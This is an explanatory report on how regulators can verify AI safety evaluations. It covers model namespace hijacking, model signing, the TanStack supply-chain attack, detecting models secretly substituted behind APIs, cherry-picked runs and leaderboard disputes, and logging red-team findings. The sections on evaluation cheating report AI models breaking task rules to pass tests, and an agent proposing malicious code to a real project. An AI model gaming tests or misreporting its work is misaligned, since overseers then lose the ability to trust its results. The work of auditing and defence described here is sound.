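Many companies build on models from Hugging Face, which identifies each model by the uploader's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, call this model namespace reuse.

They give the invented example of DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that download the model stop working, which at least alerts their owners to the problem. The risk is greater if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before the old account is deleted. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. If a stranger later registers the old name, the redirection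 ends and the programs download the stranger's model without interruption.

The researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that companies use to run AI models. On each service, they took over a name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them access to the machine running the model. They removed the code afterwards. They also found several vulnerable models on Google's Kaggle platform, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by reusable names.

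On Vertex AI, a green check mark next to a model meant that Google had verified that the model could run there. Some abandoned models still had the check mark, which a customer could easily have mistaken for an endorsement of whoever now held the name. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 says the risk remains for anyone who downloads models by name alone. Its tests are strong evidence that the attack worked on two major platforms, but they don't show whether any criminal has used it.

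Unit 42 recommends that developers request an exact version of a model, using the identifier Hugging Face gives each saved change, or keep their own copy after checking it. It also recommends that they search their code for model names, including in comments and default settings.

### Signing a model

Requesting an exact version protects a company that downloads from one site. A regulator needs a check that works wherever the files are stored and shows who vouched for them. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

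1. The developer's software hashes the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest, as it would for a dataset.
2. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
3. Anyone who wants to use the model checks the signature and compares the files with the manifest.

The developer can sign with a key that it manages or use Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore. The training software proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in its public append-only log. The developer publishes an inclusion proof with the model, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

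Suppose M consists of three files: the weights, a tokenizer (which converts text into numbers that the model can process) and a settings file. The settings include a standing instruction to refuse dangerous requests. Before release, someone deletes that instruction. With invented and shortened hashes, a user would see this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the released file | Result |
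|---|---|---|---|
| weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| tokenizer | 2f88… | 2f88… | Match |
| settings | b04a… | e95d… | Changed |

The check fails even though the weights are the same ones the red team tested. A registry that recorded only a hash of the weights would not have detected the change.

If the intruder also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest. If they sign the new manifest themselves, the signature is valid but belongs to the wrong person. The user therefore tells the checking software who should have signed, since accepting any valid signature would give very little protection.

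An employee who is allowed to sign models could still sign a substitute. If the employee uses Sigstore, the developer can find the signature by checking the public log.

None of this stops a dishonest developer, which can sign version 8 as easily as version 7. To address this, the regulator could ask the red team to make its own manifest of the files it tests and send the regulator the manifest's hash. On release day, the regulator would make a manifest of the public files in the same way and compare the two hashes. This works only if the red team has the files. If it tested M on the developer's servers, it has to trust the developer about which files were running, or rely on hardware that can sign a statement of what it loaded.

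The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not then indicate whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training. They want developers to sign a model during training and users to check it at every later step: on upload, on deployment and before using it to build another model.

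People from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer made the software, and contributors include people from Meta, Microsoft and IBM, but this support doesn't mean the software is routinely used. Sigstore said the software made it possible for Kaggle and Hugging Face to check signatures, and suggested that these sites could show the result on each model's page. Until they do, it is mostly up to users to know that a signature exists and check it themselves.

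OpenSSF is also working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add more information to the signed file, such as the sources of the training data, the model's version and the hardware used. As with model cards, the signature would protect this information from later changes but wouldn't show that it was true.

### TanStack: valid signatures on malicious software

In May 2026, a serious attack involving ordinary software showed what can go wrong when users rely on valid signatures. The safeguards were similar to those OpenSSF and Sigstore propose for models.

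TanStack is a group of free software packages for building websites. Its developers distribute them through npm, the main registry for packages written in JavaScript. After a developer approves a change to the code, GitHub's servers automatically test it, build new packages and send them to npm. The servers also attach a provenance attestation to each package, which is a statement of where it came from.

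On May 11, an attacker got malicious code to run inside this process. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), the project's own account, reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages to npm in two sets, starting at 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing one ran a program that searched the victim's computer for passwords and keys, then used them to infect other packages the victim maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including software from the AI company Mistral.

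GitHub's servers use a temporary credential to prove to npm that they are running TanStack's release process. The attacker's malicious code was running on those servers, so it could take the credential and publish packages directly, without stealing an npm password or breaking any cryptography.

The attestations on the malicious packages accurately named TanStack's code repository, its release process and GitHub's servers. A user who checked the signature, the publisher and where the packages were built would have found nothing wrong. But this kind of attestation doesn't show whether the code that ran was the code TanStack's developers meant to run.

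The same thing could happen to M. Suppose the developer's release software takes the weights from storage, packages them and signs the result. Someone who takes over this software can make it sign a different model, and the signature will carry the developer's name and appear in Sigstore's log like any other. The regulator can compare the released files with a hash from the day of the test, whereas TanStack's users had no earlier copy of the new versions. The regulator loses this advantage if the attacker takes over the process before the test, because the red team would then be testing the attacker's model.

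### Would a higher security level have stopped it?

The attestations follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. At build level 2, a hosted service makes the package and signs the provenance. At level 3, the service must also isolate each build, so that one build can't affect another or reach the signing keys.

Unit 42 described the malicious packages as the first from a self-spreading attack to carry valid level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026) disagrees, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and that a service meeting the level 3 requirements would have prevented this attack. The framework's maintainers have an interest in defending it, but their argument is convincing. The attacker planted files that a later build used and got hold of the service's signing credentials, and level 3 does not allow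 a build to do either.

Level 3 wouldn't have helped much with an attack three weeks later, because isolating the build doesn't protect against code that is already malicious when the build begins. On June 1, someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to bypass code review and add malicious code to several of the company's repositories. The release process then built at least 32 malicious packages, again with accurate provenance. SLSA's separate requirements for source code require a record of who made each change and whether anyone reviewed it. A user could refuse packages that lack this record.

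More cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another compromised package in September, also with valid provenance. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat TanStack as an isolated case. Provenance still stops an outsider from passing off a package as TanStack's without getting into TanStack's release process, but attackers have now gotten into release processes several times.

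### Approval, rebuilding and monitoring

Linsley complains that nobody reviewed individual releases once TanStack had set up automatic publishing. Eleven days after the attack, npm made an alternative generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the release process can now place a package in a queue, where it stays until a human maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can't approve a package until npm has scanned it for malware, and recommends letting automatic processes queue packages but not publish them directly.

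A person who approves every release without checking it adds little security. For M, the approver should have a specific task, such as comparing the manifest's hash with the hash from the red-team test. The approver should use a separate computer and, ideally, work for someone other than the team that wants M released. If the regulator has to approve the release, an attacker inside the company can't publish a substitute without deceiving the regulator too.

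Independent parties can also build the same package from the same source code on their own machines. If the build always gives identical results, they can compare their version with the official one, and any malicious code added during the original build will show up as a difference. This comparison can't detect malicious code that was already in the source, because every build will include it.

Independently rebuilding a model is much harder, because training M again would be extremely expensive and, as with proof-of-learning, would rarely give identical weights. But developers often process the weights after training, for instance to compress them or convert them to another format. A regulator with the tested weights could repeat those steps and check that the result matches the released files, as long as the software gives the same output every time.

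Better monitoring might have caught the TanStack attack sooner. The malicious code caused the project's tests to fail, so the normal publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during a failed run would have detected this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and found out at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload, when an outside researcher posted an analysis. Linsley admits that the team was lucky, since a more careful attacker could have left the tests working and stayed hidden for hours longer.

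For M, the equivalent would be an alert whenever someone publishes a model that has no matching test result, or whenever a signature appears in Sigstore's log outside a planned release. It also helps to refuse to install any package until it has been public for a minimum time, as some companies now do. A one-day wait would probably have protected them from TanStack's malicious versions.

### Revoking a signature

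Publishers can't always withdraw a bad release quickly. TanStack couldn't delete most of the malicious packages, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. It could only mark them as deprecated and ask npm to remove them. Linsley says this left them available to install for hours longer.

A stolen signing key is a bigger problem than one bad release, because the thief can sign any number of files with it. OpenAI faced this risk after the TanStack attack. According to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' computers and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package,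 but those two computers didn't have them yet.

OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them anyway. It checked its past signing activity for software it didn't recognize and worked with the platforms' owners to stop new approvals under the old certificates. It announced on May 13 that it wouldn't fully revoke the old macOS certificate until June 12. Macs would then block new installs and first launches of any app signed with it, including genuine ones, so OpenAI gave users a month to update. It promised to act sooner if it saw any misuse.

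This was a reasonable choice for apps, because Apple's separate approval system would block most fakes in the meantime. Developers of AI models may not have a second barrier. If a thief copied the key used to sign M, anyone who relied on the signature alone could receive a fake M until the developer revoked the key. But revoking it would also cast doubt on every genuine model and test report signed with it.

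Trustworthy dates can limit the damage from a stolen signing key. If an independent log shows that the developer signed M in March and the theft happened in May, overseers can keep accepting the March signature and reject any newer ones. Without such a log, a thief could backdate a new signature to March. Short-lived certificates like Sigstore's also help, since there is no permanent key to steal. They don't help while an attacker controls the release process itself. The TanStack attacker, for example, used a short-lived credential within minutes of obtaining it.

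Overseers also need to know if a developer revokes its signature. A regulator that checked M only on release day wouldn't notice a revocation a month later. The regulator should check again regularly, and the registry should record when and why the developer revoked the signature.

### Models that outsiders can't download

All these checks require the files, but people can use many of the most powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request to the provider's servers and receive an answer. Outsiders cannot hash the weights, whether the provider is the developer or another company that runs the model for customers.

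A provider can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and describes several ways to hide it. The provider can use the cheaper model for a random subset of requests. It can also recognize an auditor's test questions and answer those with the real model, much as Volkswagen's software cheated by recognizing emissions tests.

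There is some evidence of substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 to people who can't easily buy it from the developer. It identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. Detailed tests of three found widespread differences from the official models and signs that some were not running the model they advertised. These were unofficial resellers, so the study isn't evidence that major developers do the same.

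Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect substitution from the answers alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one that compares the provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For each question, the auditor scores the provider's answer and about a hundred answers from the trusted copy, then ranks them. If the models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. If its answers keep landing near the top or bottom, the provider is probably running a different model. The paper reports trials on compressed, further trained, jailbroken and replaced models.

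Checking that the released model is the tested one is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different ways. One may raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Another may discourage repetition or add its own instructions before the user's question. A strict test would wrongly flag some of these providers for fraud.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. The auditor sends 200 requests and runs the answers through a trusted copy of the advertised model. At each token in an answer, the copy gives a probability for every token that could come next, and an unlikely token counts as more surprising. The auditor then scores the whole answer:

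```
score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

An answer that the advertised model might plausibly have written should score near zero. The auditor then looks for the temperature at which the scores for all 200 answers balance around zero. This cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings, which affect every answer. If the provider used a substitute model for a few requests, individual answers still look odd, so the auditor counts those that score above 3.

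In theory, an honest provider should produce a score that high about once in 740 answers. Real answers don't follow the theory exactly, so the researchers generated answers with the advertised model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. They set the limit high enough that at most 5% of simulated audits would wrongly accuse an honest provider under any of those configurations.

They then tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honestly running one of two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the advertised one. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that substituted another model in 10% of requests.

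| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, related but cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
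| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, unrelated | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, related but cheaper to run | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, unrelated | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B, unrelated | 99% | 100% |

The test is cheap, at less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor. It's also very good at detecting unrelated models. The older rank-based test, adjusted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions tried with it. (The researchers made these adjustments to a competitor's method themselves, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair.)

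The results for the previous version matter most to a safety regulator, and they are the weakest. A provider that replaces M after a safety test would probably use a closely related model, such as an earlier version or the same model with some extra training. When the substitute was the developer's copy of the previous version, the test detected only 7% of cheating providers on longer answers, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. These tests also mostly use ordinary questions, and a small change that makes M more willing to help with one dangerous subject might leave its answers to those questions almost unchanged.

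The auditor also needs the weights of the advertised model. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but perhaps only the developer has M's. A regulator would then need to obtain a copy or ask the developer to do the scoring, and relying on the developer defeats much of the purpose of the audit.

An alternative is to compare M with its own past behavior. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the auditor records answers on one day and later tests whether the model behind the API has changed. If the regulator made its first recording during the red-team test, it wouldn't need the weights. This method can detect a change after the test, but it can't show that the developer gave the red team the right model.

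Some APIs also report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could use these to detect a change as small as a single step of further training. This method is far more sensitive than tests based on text alone, and it would make sense for a regulator to require access to log probabilities, which not every API currently offers. Few outsiders check for changes, partly because many providers promise that a numbered version will stay the same.

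### What counts as the same model?

Even a test that detects every change to a model can't settle whether a change matters. For example, quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it is much cheaper to run. The compressed copy has a different hash from the original, although it may behave almost identically.

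Researchers don't agree on whether serving a quantized model is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists quantization as one way providers can pass off a different model as the advertised one. *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit versions as honest but puts 4-bit versions in a separate group, with services that add their own instructions or ignore the user's temperature setting. Ten of the 36 services it classified fell into this group, so the 6.9% false-alarm rate applies only to the more conventional providers.

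System prompts (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation) cause the opposite problem, because they can change how M behaves without changing its weights or their hash. Filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, can do the same. If the red team tested M with a filter and the provider later turns the filter off, users get the right model without the protection that produced the 2 in 400 result.

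The safety claim should therefore specify everything that affected the result: the weights, any compression, the system prompt, the filter's version and the main settings. The developer can put these in the signed manifest, and should also state in advance which changes are small enough to make without another test. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably doesn't require a new red-team exercise, but 4-bit compression might.

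If M is available only through an API, the regulator can also test the released system's safety directly, using new requests of the same kind so that the provider can't recognize them. Because failures are rare, this takes many requests. Suppose M fails on 9 of 400 new requests, compared with 2 of 400 before release. If nothing had changed and the new requests were equally difficult, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. This result would give the regulator good reason to run more tests, but not enough evidence to accuse the developer of replacing M.

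## What can go wrong before an evaluation result or red-team finding is recorded?

Signatures and append-only logs can't correct a result that is already misleading when somebody records it. In the earlier French example, the cause was a faulty grading program. A misleading "2 of 400" can also come from a model that cheats, a developer that picks its best run, or a manager who softens a tester's write-up.

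### When the tested model cheats

AI models sometimes pass tests by breaking the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models tried this in some runs. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model.

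AISI used another AI model as a monitor to search the transcripts, the full records of what each model did. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the percentages as minimums. AISI's staff also review transcripts themselves for every capability evaluation it publishes, so that successes won by cheating don't inflate the score. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, so asking them can't replace this review. To the best of AISI's knowledge, the published results include no successes won by cheating, but reviewers may have missed some.

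AISI doesn't give scores from before and after its review, but another evaluator has shown how much such scores can differ. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

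| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. Its usual rule is the most natural, but it may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. A developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous would prefer the estimate in the first row, and one selling a coding assistant would prefer the estimate in the last. If the log contains only the final number, an overseer can't tell which rule produced it.

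Cheating on a test of dangerous skills usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the less worrying mistake. But some tests count success as a sign of safety, such as those that ask a model to repair security flaws in a program, and cheating on them makes the model look safer than it is.

### Picking the best of several runs

Suppose a model gives prohibited help with 5% of prompts, and its developer has promised a rate of at most 1%. In a test of 100 prompts, the model has only a small chance of failing at most once:

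```
0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99  ≈  0.006 + 0.031  =  0.037
```

That is about 3.7%. If the developer runs the test 20 times, with new prompts each time, the chance that at least one run looks this good is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.037)^20  ≈  0.53
```

So the developer has a 53% chance of getting a genuine, unedited log that shows the model meeting the limit, even though its real failure rate is five times the limit.

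M's test is longer, so a lucky pass is less likely. If M's true failure rate is 2%, a single run of 400 attempts has about a 10% chance of passing by producing four or fewer failures. With four runs, the chance that at least one passes is 34%.

An overseer who knows about all the runs can remove this advantage by pooling their results. Over twenty runs of 100 prompts, a model with a 5% failure rate will fail about 100 of the 2,000 prompts. The chance that it stays within the 1% limit overall is practically zero.

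A developer can also be selective within a single run. If M fails on six prompts and the developer drops three of them as ambiguous, the failure rate falls from 1.5% to 0.8%. Some prompts really are ambiguous, and an engineer who checks only the failures for ambiguity may not notice that this biases the result.

Outside evaluators may be working from results that someone else selected. In its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), and added a few tests of its own. An evaluator who examines all 212 scores closely may still need another way to find out whether there were more.

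### The leaderboard disputes

The best-documented dispute over selectively reported results concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the ranking, calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some providers knew they could test variants privately.

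To measure how much a company could gain by publishing only the higher of two scores, researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to the ranking. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere, the company where many of the researchers work, test nine models that year. It also says the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It estimates that testing 50 variants raises the best score by only about 11 points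 after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

A company that publishes the best of several scores is selecting for luck, so the objection stands even though LMArena is right that the gap was noise. LMArena's criticism of the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and both figures come from a simulation that assumes how much the variants differ. The margins of error on their identical copies were around 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high, which is closer to LMArena's estimate.

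LMArena's point about new votes doesn't apply to most safety tests. People keep voting on a chatbot after its release, so a lucky score becomes more accurate over time. M's red-team test ends before release, so "2 of 400" may stay in the safety claim for as long as M is on the market.

Llama 4 caused a separate dispute in April 2025. Meta had entered a variant called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in LMArena's ranking but released a different one to the public. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental variant to appeal to human voters. LMArena tightened its policies and added the public version, which ranked below several older models. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena also released the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 contests, so anyone could read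 the winning answers.

Meta had broken no explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental", although Meta hadn't mentioned that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. Meta vice president Ahmad Al-Dahle denied a further accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had other complaints about Meta by then, but his account fits what LMArena had already found.

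### From a tester's notes to the final report

A red-team finding usually passes through several people before it reaches an overseer. Suppose M gave prohibited help in nine of the 400 conversations, and the red-teamers wrote up all nine. An engineer at the developer notices that seven used one trick and two used another, and merges them into two issues. The report then gives the result as 2 of 400. The 2 counts kinds of failure and the 400 counts conversations, but a reader would naturally think that M gave prohibited help in only two conversations.

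| Change | Innocent reason | Effect on the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loses a finding | It was in a chat message that nobody copied into the system | The failure is missing from the count |
| Someone merges findings | They have the same cause, so one repair may fix them all | Frequent failures look rare |
| Someone lowers the severity | The instructions M gave contained an error | The finding drops out of a summary that lists only serious ones |
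| Someone rewords a finding | The original would help people repeat the attack | "Complete instructions" becomes "some relevant information" |

Changes often have innocent reasons, so an overseer shouldn't treat every change as an attack. Developers also need to merge duplicate findings to decide what to fix first. A change becomes a problem when the new version replaces the old one.

Little public evidence shows how often findings change before they are recorded. There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer secretly downgrading a red-teamer's finding, but testers often sign confidentiality agreements, so such a case could easily stay hidden. More is known about developers' rights over outside evaluators' reports, because the evaluators have started to describe them.

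OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, but it made no redactions and their conclusions stayed the same.

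These notes are useful, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they appear only in published reports. If a developer vetoes a review, the public sees nothing. A developer with veto rights over several reviews could therefore allow only the favorable ones to be published, much as Chatbot Arena let companies test several model variants and publish only the best score.

### Declared redactions

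Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: the information might help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive. Readers can see from a declared redaction that something is missing, who removed it and roughly why, but a concealed change leaves them believing that the report is complete.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually large example of declared redaction. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data and judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still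 disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know that METR's conclusions rest largely on evidence they can't see. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, relying on judgments that outsiders can't check will prevent it from developing safety standards. This objection is strong where experts disagree about what the evidence means, but weaker for a question like how many times M failed, which a trusted evaluator can answer by counting.

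A public version can also leave out important nuance without containing a false statement. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. Readers who had only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

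A developer can redact a finding and keep the log verifiable by leaving the finding's hash in place. The public can then see how many findings the developer redacted, and a regulator with the full text can check that it matches the hashes.

The evaluator's habits also affect how much a declaration reveals. When people asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had taken out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. In a February 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Both statements are much more informative than a bare note that "some details have been removed".

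### Keeping the original finding

The simplest protection for a red-team finding is for the tester to sign it and keep a copy before the developer sees it. If the developer's contract forbids testers to keep dangerous material, they can keep a signed hash of the finding instead and send it to the regulator the same day. If the regulator receives nine hashes but the report lists only two failures, it can ask what happened to the other seven findings without having read any of them.

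This works less well if the red-teamers are the developer's employees, and it doesn't work at all for findings the testers never write down. If software carries out the attacks, there may be no independent person to hold a copy. The software would then have to send the hashes directly to the regulator, and the developer might still control that software.

Changes to a finding should be new entries in the log, each with an author, a time and a reason:

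```
entry 88   finding 12   severity: critical         red-teamer A
entry 93   finding 12   severity: critical → low   engineer B   "instructions contain an error"
entry 94   finding 12   objection to entry 93      red-teamer A "the error is easy to correct"
```

The overseer can now read both opinions and decide who is right. Similarly, an entry that merges seven findings should link to all seven, so anyone can recover the original count. METR (2026) did something like this with its own work when it published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Each review has an appendix that describes how the two reviews differ.

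If a developer lowers the severity of 300 minor findings for good reasons, a single unjustified downgrade is harder to find among them. The overseer could start with the changes that move a result across the pass threshold.

Raw transcripts are also worth keeping, because a score can't be checked without them. In July 2026 an AI agent in an AISI test proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Because AISI had the records of all 122 runs, its staff could search them all for similar behavior. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. But AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may leave outside evaluators too little time to read carefully.

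### Registering runs before they start

To give the overseer an independent count of the runs, the developer could register each one in an append-only log that the regulator or a witness also checks, and get a number for it before the first prompt. The entry should include:

- the hash of the model's manifest and of the prompts
- the number of attempts and the pass limit
- the version of the grading program, and the rules for excluding a prompt or scoring a run in which the model cheated

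With these rules in place, the developer can't wait to see which treatment of cheating gives the number it wants. Suppose M's register looks like this when the developer submits run 4 as its evidence:

```
run 1   March 2   model 7c1e…   400 attempts   11 failures
run 2   March 3   model 7c1e…   400 attempts   stopped after 212 ("server error")
run 3   March 4   model 7c1e…   400 attempts   no result
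run 4   March 5   model 7c1e…   400 attempts   2 failures
```

The regulator can see that M failed 13 times in the two complete runs, a rate of 1.6%, which is over the limit. It would ask for the transcripts of the 212 attempts in run 2 and an explanation of run 3. If the developer removed run 3, the numbering would have a gap, and the log would no longer match the root that the regulator holds.

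Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, under which LMArena would permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. LMArena plans a weaker rule. If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. LMArena also defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best model, which is reasonable. Developers run thousands of tests while they build a model, and few of these relate to a safety claim, so a regulator might require registration only for tests that use the final model or the official prompts.

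A register with no missing numbers can still be incomplete. The developer might stop any run that reaches a fifth failure, blame a technical fault and start again. If M's true failure rate is 2%, the developer would need about ten starts on average to get a passing run. One server error wouldn't prove tampering, but nine in a row would be hard to explain. The regulator can discourage the practice by requiring the developer to report partial results and by counting any unexplained stop as a failed run.

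A run that the developer never registers is harder to catch. The developer could copy M to another computer, test it there as often as it likes, and register a run only when it has a model and a set of prompts that pass. The regulator could look for traces elsewhere, such as server logs that contain more test conversations than the register does. Human red-teaming is fairly easy to trace because it leaves contracts, invoices and people who remember it. Automated tests are harder to trace because 400 short conversations might cost only a few dollars of computing and be difficult to distinguish from the developer's other work.

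The regulator can make secret rehearsals less useful by supplying new prompts after the developer has registered the run. A model that fails 5% of the time and passed a private rehearsal by luck has only a 3.7% chance of failing at most once in the next 100 prompts. Rehearsing would still help a developer that tried many variants of M and chose the one that did best on this kind of question, though that variant might not be safer in ordinary use. The regulator also has to keep its prompts secret until the run begins, write enough of them for every test, and make sure they are as hard as the old ones.

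Giving evaluators broader access might reveal some unregistered runs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who can search internal records and talk to engineers are more likely to hear about a test that went badly than those who receive a folder of results. But they still depend on someone having written about the test or being willing to mention it. The regulator would need evidence from the hardware to rule out a secret run on a particular machine.

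## Can an evaluation result be checked without trusting the developer?

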